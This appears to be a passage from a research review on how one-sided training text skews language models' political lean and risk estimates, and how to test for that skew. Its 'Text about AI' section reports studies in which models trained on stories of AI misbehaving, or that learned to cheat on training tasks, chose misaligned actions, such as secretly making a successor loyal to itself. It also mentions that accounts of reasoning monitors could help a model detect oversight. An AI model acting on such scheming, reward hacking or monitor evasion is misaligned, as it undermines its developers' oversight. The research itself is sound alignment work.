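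### Advocates' text

Think tanks publish far less than governments, but concentrated training on their text can still change a model's answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) copied questions and answers word for word from American think tanks' public explainers, 147 from the right (the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute) and 92 from the left (the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress). They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then had a model rate each copy's answers on ten other subjects, on a scale from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing).

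The untrained model averaged 0.58. Training on the right-wing set lowered the average by 0.07, and training on the left-wing set raised it by 0.11. The copy trained on right-wing explainers fell from 0.63 to 0.49 on the environment, although its training text was about taxes and economic policy. Graham and colleagues ran each version only once, and the left-wing set covered a few of the tested subjects, such as criminal justice. They take the result as evidence that ordinary human advocacy can produce a broad shift, but not as a measure of how broad the shift usually is.

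Their more controlled experiments used answers written by another model. Training on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions moved GPT-4.1's average by 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left, depending on which school of economics the answers followed. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers roughly halved the leftward shift and reduced the rightward shift even more. A one-sided collection makes up far less than half of a real training corpus.

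Another of their datasets is close to pure filtered evidence. It contains 50 answers from an imaginary supplement seller, in which every claim has research behind it but the emphasis always favours the product. The team trained a model on these answers, tested it on users with dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly it objected, from 0 to 1. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.74 without this training.

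The effect may come from tone rather than the selection of facts. The team also trained models on two versions of the same accurate advice about food safety. The plain version raised the score to 0.82, while a version in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered it to 0.58. Collections written to mock old fears or mourn ignored warnings also have a strong tone, so an experiment on them would need to vary the tone and the choice of cases separately.

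All of these datasets were conversations in which the model gave the slanted answers. A collection of warnings normally reaches a model as documents, and this difference may matter a good deal. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the two forms. In one part, the researchers trained models on conversations that stated liberal or conservative views. The models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on more distant ones, but the training still affected results on a separate test for gender bias.

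In the other part, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis (finding and treating conditions that would never have harmed the patient). The documents changed the models' sentiment on questions directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on downstream tasks, where a model has to use what it learned. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over into actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

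This is somewhat at odds with Slocum's experiments, in which models applied implanted claims to software and budgets. One possible reason is that a false oven temperature has an obvious use in a task about ovens, while documents about overdiagnosis mostly suggest an attitude to medicine. If the ICML result holds for technological risk, training on stories about ignored warnings could make a model write more negatively about the hazards in those stories without changing the monitoring budget it drafts for a new hazard. But the study measured sentiment rather than probability, so it doesn't show whether the models' estimates of harm changed.

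### Text about AI

Text about AI can also change how a model itself behaves, possibly because the model uses the text as a guide to its role. A model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous AI could learn that an AI assistant is likely to act treacherously. Such text might therefore make models less aligned, meaning less inclined to act as their developers intend. Tice and colleagues call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

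The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. To test them, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on books, essays and podcasts about AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers also generated thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. They added 5.5 billion tokens of this text to the training of two of the models, using documents in which the AI chose badly for one model and documents in which it chose well for the other.

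Training a model on documents that match the test questions is close to teaching to the test, so the team wrote none for the other 1,503 questions. The table shows how often each model chose a bad action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
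| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the hopeful text clearly extends beyond the situations it describes, while the gloomy text did harm only on the matching questions, where it added six points. The team trained each model only once, so even those six points could partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Filtering made a larger difference, but the filter removed most writing about AI, gloomy or not, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the loss of gloomy text.

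The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the hopeful text. Surprisingly, the model trained on the gloomy text now behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. However, when they added gloomy text only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

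These scores measure the model's conduct, not its estimate of risk, which could rise or fall while its conduct improved. The hopeful documents are themselves curated, and every AI in them chooses well. A model that treated them as a record of how AI systems behave would predict that AI systems never misbehave. But the documents also often explain the bad option and why it was tempting, which might raise the model's estimate of risk.

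*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. Standard safety training made the models behave well in ordinary chat but not when they worked as agents. Training on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character removed the wider misalignment. This result also suggests that training text about the meaning of an act affects a model's other behavior once it has learned that act.

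### Stories for machines to read

Hyperstition, a project that produces fiction as training data, generated 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each and released them publicly. According to its report *Special Persona Training*, each story features angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to humanity, in settings such as ancient Egypt or the Great Depression, and illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models. The beings' name is a placeholder, so that a developer can substitute a rare symbol and later tell the model that it is one of them. The project hoped to avoid competing with decades of fiction about murderous computers by giving the model a character with no bad reputation.

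Some principles were hard to turn into stories because the corpus was supposed to be wholesome. A story about reducing existential risk seemed to need a villain who wanted to end the world, and a story against racism seemed to need a racist character.

The results so far are modest. Tice and colleagues tested 28,872 stories of this kind, as well as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast machine companion. Both did much worse than documents that directly described AI systems making difficult choices. A model trained on the angel stories chose fewer bad actions than the ordinary model when told that it was one of the beings. But its other training text had been through the AI filter, which improved behaviour by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

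Hyperstition's report calls the outcome mildly positive, and its author is now more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character. The author also doubts that it is wise to mislead a deployed model about whether it is an angel. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seem to work better than plots, which fits the earlier suggestion that slogans may skew a model more than case histories do, although the slogans here were about a character, not a risk.

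### Why small doses sometimes win

The studies used very different amounts of text and measured different things.

| Study | One-sided text | Comparison | What changed | Survival after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 to 64,000 examples of state news | Matched unscripted news; web pages | Favourability to a government | Survived a short course; weaker if the course was in Chinese |
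| Graham and colleagues (think tanks) | 92 or 147 questions and answers | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Political lean on other subjects | Untested: the text came after post-training |
| *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* | Synthetic documents on three subjects | Conversations stating political views | Sentiment on direct questions only | Unknown |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens about AI | Ordinary and filtered web text | Choice of action | Hopeful text: yes. Gloomy text: reversed, unless added late |

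Fewer than 100 questions and answers changed one model's political tone, while billions of tokens about bad AI barely changed how another model behaved. Timing probably explains some of the difference. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens of hopeful text in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as ten times as much text spread throughout pretraining. After post-training, the two models chose the bad action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. The form of the text probably matters too, since the think-tank answers trained the model directly on what to say. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and political tone may be easier to shift than a choice between two actions.

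A collection of warnings in an ordinary corpus has neither advantage, because it consists of documents that usually appear well before the end of training. Its effect is probably smaller than most of these experiments suggest, unless a developer saves it for midtraining.

Later training adds more uncertainty, because commercial models go through much heavier post-training than any of the models in the table. This includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several recent attempts to shape models' values with documents added between pretraining and post-training. The results are mixed. In one study the effects lasted through reinforcement learning. In another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length, and in a third they were weaker when a model had to resist pressure.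 It is unclear whether a slanted estimate of risk would last longer than a slanted value.

### Filtering gloomy text or adding hopeful text

If text about misbehaving AI makes models behave worse, a developer could remove it or try to outweigh it. Tice's team found that outweighing it worked better. They think the filtered model did less well because its training data contained very little about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. They suggest that developers could add hopeful text, put existing discussions of misalignment in a better context, and filter only especially harmful material. Such material might include detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use them to tell when someone is watching.

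Critics of filtering say that a model's ignorance would not last, because a capable model could discover for itself that deception is sometimes useful. Researchers also want AI systems to help make their successors safe, which is hard for a system that has never read about how AI systems might fail. Supporters reply that they aim to change what a model is inclined to do, not to hide information from it, just as a developer who trains a model on more mathematics than code isn't hiding code. This is a good defence of adding text but a weaker defence of filtering, because a filter that flags 9% of a corpus removes a lot of information whatever its purpose.

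Gloomy text in training data could matter a lot if it affects the character of early AI systems and people rely on those systems to make later ones safe. Some critics accept that such text may affect today's models but doubt that it will matter once AI systems have redesigned themselves many times, and they may be right about the distant result.

Another worry is that the hypothesis will discourage honest public discussion. People who dislike warnings about AI could say that the warnings are the real danger, and people with warnings to give might keep quiet. Supporters mostly answer that developers should change the training and leave human conversation alone. They add that self-censorship would change next to nothing in a training set of trillions of tokens. Tice's figures support this. The extra gloomy text that added six points, and only on matching questions, equaled about 850,000 essays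 of 5,000 words. Withholding one essay about AI risk deprives readers of an argument without detectably affecting any model. The whole body of writing about AI may still have some effect, as the filtering result suggests, but only developers can do anything about that.

The hardest objection to answer is that these methods may damage a model's knowledge of risk, because the experiments did not measure that. Tice and colleagues found that adding hopeful text lowered average scores on seven general tests by two to four percentage points, but those tests covered things like school science, arithmetic and following instructions, not the dangers of AI. A filter would remove many of the surveys and expert opinions that models seem to repeat when asked about extinction. Adding hopeful text would keep them but surround them with millions of invented cases in which everything went well. Either method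 could produce a model that behaves better but gives worse advice about AI risk, so a developer who tries one should check the model's estimates as well as its behavior.

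## How to detect a skew in a model's risk estimates

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models about the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from AI. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and the survey cost about $35. If models' beliefs about technological risk are skewed, the skew should show up in answers like these, but it is hard to say what it would look like.

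The models' median answer was 10%, twice the median among the AI researchers who had answered the same question, although the researchers' mean was higher, at 16.2%. The researchers also disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the models. The models' figure uses the average of each model's five runs, which reduces the spread, but a rough calculation from Kauk's reliability figures gives a standard deviation of only about 6 points for single answers.

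More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of 3 cents per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 3.4 points for models released since 5 March 2026 and 5.5 points for older ones. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate, although the maximum setting raised the top of the models' own 90% ranges by 2.7 points on average.

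### Where the 10% could come from

The models may be repeating polls. A model that copied the researchers' median would also have said 5%, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys or experts. But Kauk counted these references by keyword, which is weak evidence of where the numbers came from, because a model can mention experts without using their estimate or use it without mentioning them.

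Models' answers also vary less than people's on subjects that nobody polls. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares people's and models' estimates of the probability that the man in a scenario is the pilot. The standard deviation was about 15 points among people, 6 to 7 across repeated answers from GPT-4o, and under 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts simulated by a model also varied less than human experts. Polls may explain why the models settled near 10%, but models' answers can evidently be uniform without them.

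Models may also agree with each other because they share training text, whereas human experts have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety research. The disagreement may have caused the differences in reading, rather than the reverse, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. But large models have presumably all trained on text from both camps, which removes one reason for them to differ.

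Models also share mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one large set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 settled questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

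Spiro's figure is less striking than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. If two people guessed at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions of which 40% turn out "yes", their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Correlating the forecasts separately for the "yes" and "no" questions would avoid this problem. Spiro suggests that overlapping data, similar post-training and similar model designs may explain the correlation, but did not try to separate their effects.

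Post-training could also push the answers together. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) reports that models without instruction tuning, a form of post-training, overstated the uncertainty of outcomes, while tuned models were overconfident. Those models are old now, but anyone can easily repeat the comparison by putting Kauk's question to an open model before and after its post-training. If the 10% appears only afterwards, the pretraining corpus is probably not its direct source.

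The explanation most favourable to the models is that their estimates reflect real information about risk. In *Probing LLM World Models* (2025), the median of a model's repeated guesses at quantities such as economic statistics and election results was more accurate than a single answer, so the guesses did contain information about the world. This explanation would fit the higher estimates from expensive models and the growing agreement among newer ones. However, expensive models may have memorised more of the literature on AI risk, and newer models may share more of their training data.

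Agreement between models doesn't show that their risk estimates are accurate, because they can share the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on claims known to be true or false. Even after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families hardly helped. Shared inputs can by themselves produce agreement, whether or not they are correct, so close agreement is better evidence of shared inputs than of accuracy.

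Gorbett and colleagues could count the errors because they knew the correct answers. The question about AI has no known answer, because we have no set of past civilisations that built advanced AI from which to calculate a rate. Models could all answer 10% because they trained on the same essays or because the risk is 10%, and the data would look the same. Kauk's survey is therefore a good record of what models state, but it cannot show whether their estimates are too high or too low.

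### Scoring answers against a record

A skew can be measured only where the outcomes are known. A tester could define a class of past warnings, ask a model what share of them proved true, and compare the answer with the record:

skew = log-odds(model's answer) − log-odds(recorded rate).

A score of zero means the model's answer matches the record, and a negative score means the model underestimates how often warnings come true. By the selection formula, a model that had just learned the proportions in a curated collection would score the natural logarithm of the collection's inclusion ratio, so the tester can convert any score back into a ratio by exponentiating it.

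Suppose a model answers that 10% of the warnings in Mazur's class proved true, when 18 of 31 did. The log-odds are −2.20 for the answer and 0.33 for the record, so the score is −2.52. A corpus that over-represented false alarms about twelvefold would produce this answer. Given the sampling error in Mazur's 31 cases, the factor could be anywhere from 6 to 26.

Before blaming the corpus, the tester would have to rule out other explanations. The model may apply a stricter standard for "proved true" than Mazur did, so the question should include the rule for judging cases. The model may also give low percentages for everything. To check this, the tester could ask about rates that nobody campaigns over, such as the share of new restaurants that close within five years, and subtract the model's average score on those questions. Using many classes of warnings with different recorded rates would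 also help. A model that answers 10% every time would look badly skewed on a class where 58% came true and perfectly calibrated on one where 10% did, even though its answers don't distinguish between the two.

The tester should ask the model for a number, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models do not use words like "unlikely" quite as people do. The tester should also average the answers from several runs. In Kauk's data, the reliability of a single run was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging five runs raised it to 0.85. Finally, the tester should switch off web search, as in Kauk's survey, because otherwise the score will partly reflect whatever the search returned.

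### Models and measured frequencies

Apparently nobody has computed such a score for warnings, or compared current models' estimates with the records on industrial accidents or causes of death. The closest work is *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models know ordinary facts about the American population. It draws on ten sources, including health surveys, labour statistics and arrest records, for questions such as how likely a 16-year-old is to have used marijuana. A model scores 0 if it does no better than treating every answer as equally likely, and 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data.

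On questions with one characteristic, such as age, the best models averaged 22 when the researchers calculated probabilities from how strongly the model favoured each answer, and 41 when they asked for the probability outright. On questions that combined two to five characteristics, the best averages were 17 and 33 respectively. A rule that gave everyone the population average scored 46 on a set of 63 of these harder questions, and every model would have scored near zero if that rule had been the zero point. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but still poorly, and today's models may well do better again.

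Other comparisons gave similar results. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), Marzoev and colleagues tested six leading models on numerical estimation. According to the summary in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the estimates were often inaccurate and overconfident, and more reasoning made little difference. The estimates were still more useful as a starting point for analysis than no estimate. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models did not resemble the epidemiology of any real population.

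Models can be wrong about measured frequencies, but those errors alone don't show the cause. A model might be wrong because its training data overrepresents some events relative to how often they happen, or because it is bad at estimating. To separate these causes, a tester needs a subject where an event's share of the text and its share of actual occurrences are both known and very different.

Causes of death are a good subject for testing a model for skew. In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, heart disease and cancer account for 56% of the American deaths compared but only 7% of the news coverage. On the odds scale, the news under-represents them about seventeenfold. A model's estimate of their share of these deaths would be close to 7% if it had learned from the news alone, and close to 56% if it had learned the mortality statistics.

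*CogBias* (2026) cites experiments from around 1980 in which people overestimated memorable hazards, such as plane crashes and homicides. Text also contains information about perceived risk. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff used numerical representations of text and of people's free associations to predict how risky people find 1,004 things, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. A model's estimates could therefore match people's perceptions very accurately, so a tester should compare them with those perceptions as well as with the death rates.

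A current model would probably pass the test on major causes of death because mortality tables are common on the web. Passing would not show that its estimates are free of skew on warnings, which have no such tables. Failing would be more informative, because if a model's estimates followed news coverage even where good statistics exist, they would probably also follow it where statistics are lacking.

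### Counting what the corpus contains

A tester can examine a training corpus directly if it is public. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this for state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They listed 1,183 web addresses of state outlets and extracted every matching page from two open corpora. After they dropped countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left only 58 million, so a tester has to check how a developer deduplicates before deciding which count to use.

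The balance of a corpus can also change without anyone writing differently. The share of English state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The balance of pages about the history of technology could shift in the same way if industrial health agencies blocked crawlers and hobby sites about old inventions did not.

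Searching by web address would find pages from Pessimists Archive or the *Late lessons* reports, but it would miss retellings on other sites. Li's team found that state outlets supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages. When Waight and colleagues searched a different corpus by wording, they matched about eight times that share, mostly on sites other than the state outlets' own. A search by wording would still miss anecdotes that writers retell in their own words. A better search would start from a list of several hundred past warnings, find the passages that mention each one, and have a classifier record whether the passage treats the warning as right or wrong.

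A similar method has already been used for politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models, classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight policy positions, such as stricter migration rules, and then measured the models' own positions. The stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and most of the models already showed the pattern before post-training.

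For warnings, the tester could compare the model's answer with both the recorded rate at which they came true and the share of passages that treat them as true. Suppose 58% of the warnings in a class came true, 15% of the passages treat them as true, and the model answers 12%. The model's answer is then much closer to the rate in the text than to the recorded rate. If this happened in twenty classes with different rates, it would be good evidence that the model takes its rates from the text.

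A match between the skew in a model's estimates and the skew in its training corpus would still be only a correlation. People who rate answers during post-training may have read articles that are also in the corpus, and their ratings could skew the model in the same direction. Comparing models from different developers may not help much, because Ceron and colleagues found that different pretraining corpora had very similar stances on the eight issues they studied.

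### Memorised passages

Most developers keep their training data secret, but a tester can give a model the opening of a distinctive passage and see whether it produces the rest, as Waight's team did with state phrases. A long, nearly exact completion is strong evidence that the passage or a copy of it was in the training data, though it doesn't show that the passage changed the model's risk estimates. If the model can't complete the passage, that is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models do not memorise most of the text they train on.

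Memorisation can also spoil the skew score. A model that had trained on a review of Mazur's book might answer 58% from memory and still treat warnings as nearly always wrong in all its other work. To catch such leaks, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence, though some of those may just have been easy. Plečko and colleagues looked for a link between a model's scores and signs that it had already seen the questions, and found none.

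The safest remedy is to use a record that has never been published. A researcher could code the outcomes of the episodes that Lawless's team left out of its casebook, then test models on those outcomes before releasing the data. The test would work only once, since the next generation of models might train on the answers.

### Rewording, reversing and translating the question

A skew is weak if it disappears when the tester rephrases the question. Ceron and colleagues put each of their 239 political statements to the models in 72 versions, combining paraphrases, a negation and a reversed statement with 12 different instructions. They collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement, and counted a stance as strong only if it held across them.

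Reversed questions are especially useful because the probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) describes a model whose totals were well below that, which suggests a bias towards low numbers.

The same check could greatly change the result for the invented model that put the share of Mazur's warnings that proved true at 10%. Suppose the tester asks what share proved mistaken, and the model gives an answer of 60%. That implies 40% proved true, which reduces the apparent over-representation of false alarms from twelvefold to twofold. Averaging the two answers on the log-odds scale gives 21% proved true, or a fivefold over-representation. The tester could then conclude that the model probably overestimates the share of false alarms but has no settled estimate.

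A contradiction proves that a model has made an error, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues illustrate this with the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a tester can see that without knowing any arithmetic. But such a tester can't distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes their shared error. The other four errors stay hidden. The errors of a model trained thoroughly on foolish fears might stay hidden in the same way, if it consistently gave 6% for true warnings and 94% for false alarms.

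Asking a model the same question in several languages can help identify the source of a skew. If a collection of failed warnings and its retellings exist mainly in English, the model might give lower risk estimates in English than in Korean. Such a difference would be some evidence that the collection caused the skew, but translation can change a question's meaning, and the warnings that Korean writers discuss may really have come true more often. Finding no difference would prove little, because a skew from English text could be the same in every language. When Slocum and colleagues used English documents to implant false claims in models, the claims also appeared in the models' Korean answers.

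### Tracing an answer to its documents

Researchers use attribution methods to try to find which training documents made a model more likely to give an answer. An exact test would remove a document, retrain the model and see what changed. Retraining for each of billions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically or look for documents that resemble the answer.

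This works best when an answer depends on a few documents, as the name of an obscure inventor might. A base rate probably depends on many. If a model learned it from 50,000 passages about old warnings, each passage would have a tiny effect, and the ten most influential documents could be pages that happen to contain the phrase "10% of warnings". A document's resemblance to the answer is an even weaker guide to its influence, because a document can match an answer without having caused it.

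Attributing a model's estimates to groups of documents would be more useful. A developer could remove every retelling of the cases in a collection, train a smaller model without them and compare its estimates with those of an otherwise identical model trained with them. If the estimates differed by more than chance, the retellings would be responsible, but not necessarily because of how the cases were selected, since removing the retellings would also remove a lot of text about old technology.

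### An experiment that varies only the selection

To separate the effect of selection from that of subject matter, a researcher has to control what goes into training. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) provide a good design for this in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, although they were studying whether models do better on tests whose vocabulary matches their corpus. They trained models from scratch on different selections from the same corpus, always with 70 billion tokens and the same settings. They repeated each run with three random seeds to see how much results varied by chance. As they selected text more strictly to match the target tests, scores on those tests rose, while scores on other tests showed no trend.

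An experiment on warnings could start with a list of 1,000 invented warnings about invented technologies, with 400 marked as having come true. The warnings are invented because models already know many real cases and people dispute how some of those turned out, though real cases would be more natural. A language model would write accounts of about 500 tokens each, all in the same plain tone. No account would state an overall rate or draw a moral. The researcher would then train copies of one open model on four kinds of text.

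| Training text | How the researcher chooses it | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist list | 200 cases, with false alarms ten times as likely to enter | 6% |
| Doom list | 200 cases, with true warnings ten times as likely to enter | 87% |
| Unselected sample | 200 cases at random | 40% |
| Neutral text | Accounts of the same technologies that mention no warnings | None |

The unselected sample is a control, as unscripted news was for Waight and colleagues. It contains the same kind of text as the two lists, so any difference in results must come from the choice of cases. The neutral text controls for the effect of training a model on more text about technology.

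Every copy would train on 5 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text, with the special text making up 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. For the lists and the unselected sample, that gives 5, 50 or 500 accounts of each case. For half of the copies trained on those three kinds of text, every account would include a note explaining how the compiler chose the cases, including the tenfold preference. The note would contain enough information for a model to correct for the selection. With three seeds, each with a fresh draw of cases, the design needs 63 training runs. To save money, the researcher could continue training an existing pretrained model, then repeat the most interesting comparisons with models trained from scratch.

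The researcher would first check that each copy can recall individual cases. The researcher would then ask each copy to estimate what share of all the warnings in the register came true, and how likely it is that particular warnings left out of every list came true. Each copy would also be asked to estimate the risk from a new hazard, draft a monitoring budget for it and answer questions about unrelated base rates. Repeating these tests after giving every copy the same post-training would show whether any effect lasts.

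If the copies absorbed the lists completely, the optimist and doom copies' answers would differ by 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6, on the log-odds scale. The real gap would probably be smaller. For example, if the optimist copies answered 30% and the doom copies 50%, the gap would be 0.85, or about 18% of the full effect.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Optimist copies answer lowest and doom copies highest, by a margin that grows with the dose and exceeds the differences between seeds | Selection causes a skew |
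| The same order appears for left-out warnings and new hazards | The skew extends beyond the listed cases |
| Both lists move the answers in the same direction | Reading about warnings matters more than which warnings they are |
| The gap shrinks in copies that saw the note | Models can make some use of information about selection |
| Answers differ but budgets do not | Only the stated probability has changed |
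| No gap, although the copies recall the cases | Selection has little effect at these doses |
| No gap, and the copies cannot recall the cases | The training was too weak to test anything |

The researcher should decide in advance how large a gap can be ignored. A reasonable limit might be 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which would move an estimate of 40% to about 45%. If the experiment could not rule out a larger gap, failing to find one would not refute the skew.

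It would also help to train copies of the model on slogans alone, such as "people always panic about new technology". If their risk estimates shifted more than those of the copies trained on lists of cases, researchers should worry more about the slogans people quote from these lists than about the lists themselves.

Even if the experiment found a clear skew, commercial models might not have one, because that depends on how many accounts of each case were in their training data. The corpus search could estimate this by counting how often writers retell each real case. If it took 50 accounts per case to move the estimates and most real cases had five, the collections would be mostly harmless, except possibly for the few cases that are retold most often.

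## How models should weigh selected sources

A model with skewed estimates might still answer well if it notices that the evidence in its prompt is one-sided. Researchers can test this much more easily than the effects of training, because they control every word in the prompt. In tests so far, models can often spot a bad source when asked about it directly, but they use this ability much less when doing another task.

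### More examples or a higher rate

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave 39 statements about two animal communities to nine models and 100 people. The statements were favourable in 18 of 26 cases for the larger community and 9 of 13 for the smaller, or 69% for each. When asked to pick a teammate, people chose the smaller community 46% of the time, while the models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in a company, people chose the smaller firm 40% of the time and models 31%.

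Choosing the larger community isn't necessarily a mistake, since the task forced a choice and a rate of 69% is a little more reliable when it comes from 26 statements than from 13. A control experiment gives clearer evidence. Four models chose between a larger group with a slightly lower favourable share and a smaller group with a slightly higher one, such as 16 out of 24 against 9 out of 13. They still preferred the larger group in seven of eight tests, though the mistake was easy to make because the shares differed by only two or three percentage points. When the groups had about the same number of statements but their shares differed by 13 points or more, the models favoured the higher share in seven of eight tests.

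The models could therefore use a rate, but the number of statements could outweigh it. Suppose someone is comparing two chemicals, and 40 of 60 studies of the first are reassuring, compared with 14 of 20 for the second. The second has the better record, but a model might prefer the first because its manufacturer paid for more studies.

### Flaws that models catch only in isolation

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source described a sensible method and reported either valid statistics or impossible ones. In one thread, an analyst used a sample of 2,400 to estimate how many customers a company keeps, and gave a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for that sample size.

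When the models saw this claim alone and were told to review the statistics, they identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In a thread where the other three sources all disagreed with the analyst, they mostly did not flag it. Across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the analyst's margin in 15% of its written reasoning, but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases. Subtler flaws were harder to catch even in isolation. For example, when a p-value was smaller than the test could produce, no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time.

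Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts that told the models to check the statistics. They concluded that these produced only blanket scepticism, but their figures suggest that, for the strongest models, the prompts reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones. On their scale, 0 means that the model's estimate follows the other sources and 1 means that it follows the analyst. A prompt to check whether each source's numbers were consistent lowered Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. The same checklist increased the influence of both kinds of statistics on two weaker models.

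Even a model that caught every such flaw could still be misled by a curated collection, whose entries may all be accurate.

### Speakers with a motive

A model might still discount a collection if it considers why someone made it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a mathematical account of a sensible listener. The account assumes that a speaker chooses words to increase

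λ × (benefit to the listener) + (1 − λ) × (benefit to the speaker),

where λ is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a purely altruistic one. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to the probable quality of the product. Praise from a friend who gains nothing should count for a lot, while praise from a stranger on a $1,000 commission should count for little.

In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, four leading models of the time followed this account closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. Three reasoning models did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72. The researchers then gave three models the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed, and the correlations fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at most. Some of this drop may not be a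 failure, because a real advert contains information about the product that the mathematical account ignores. But sponsored segments are an easy case, since the speaker's motive is fairly plain. When a journalist retells a foolish fear from someone else's list, nothing in the retelling shows the motive of the person who compiled the list.

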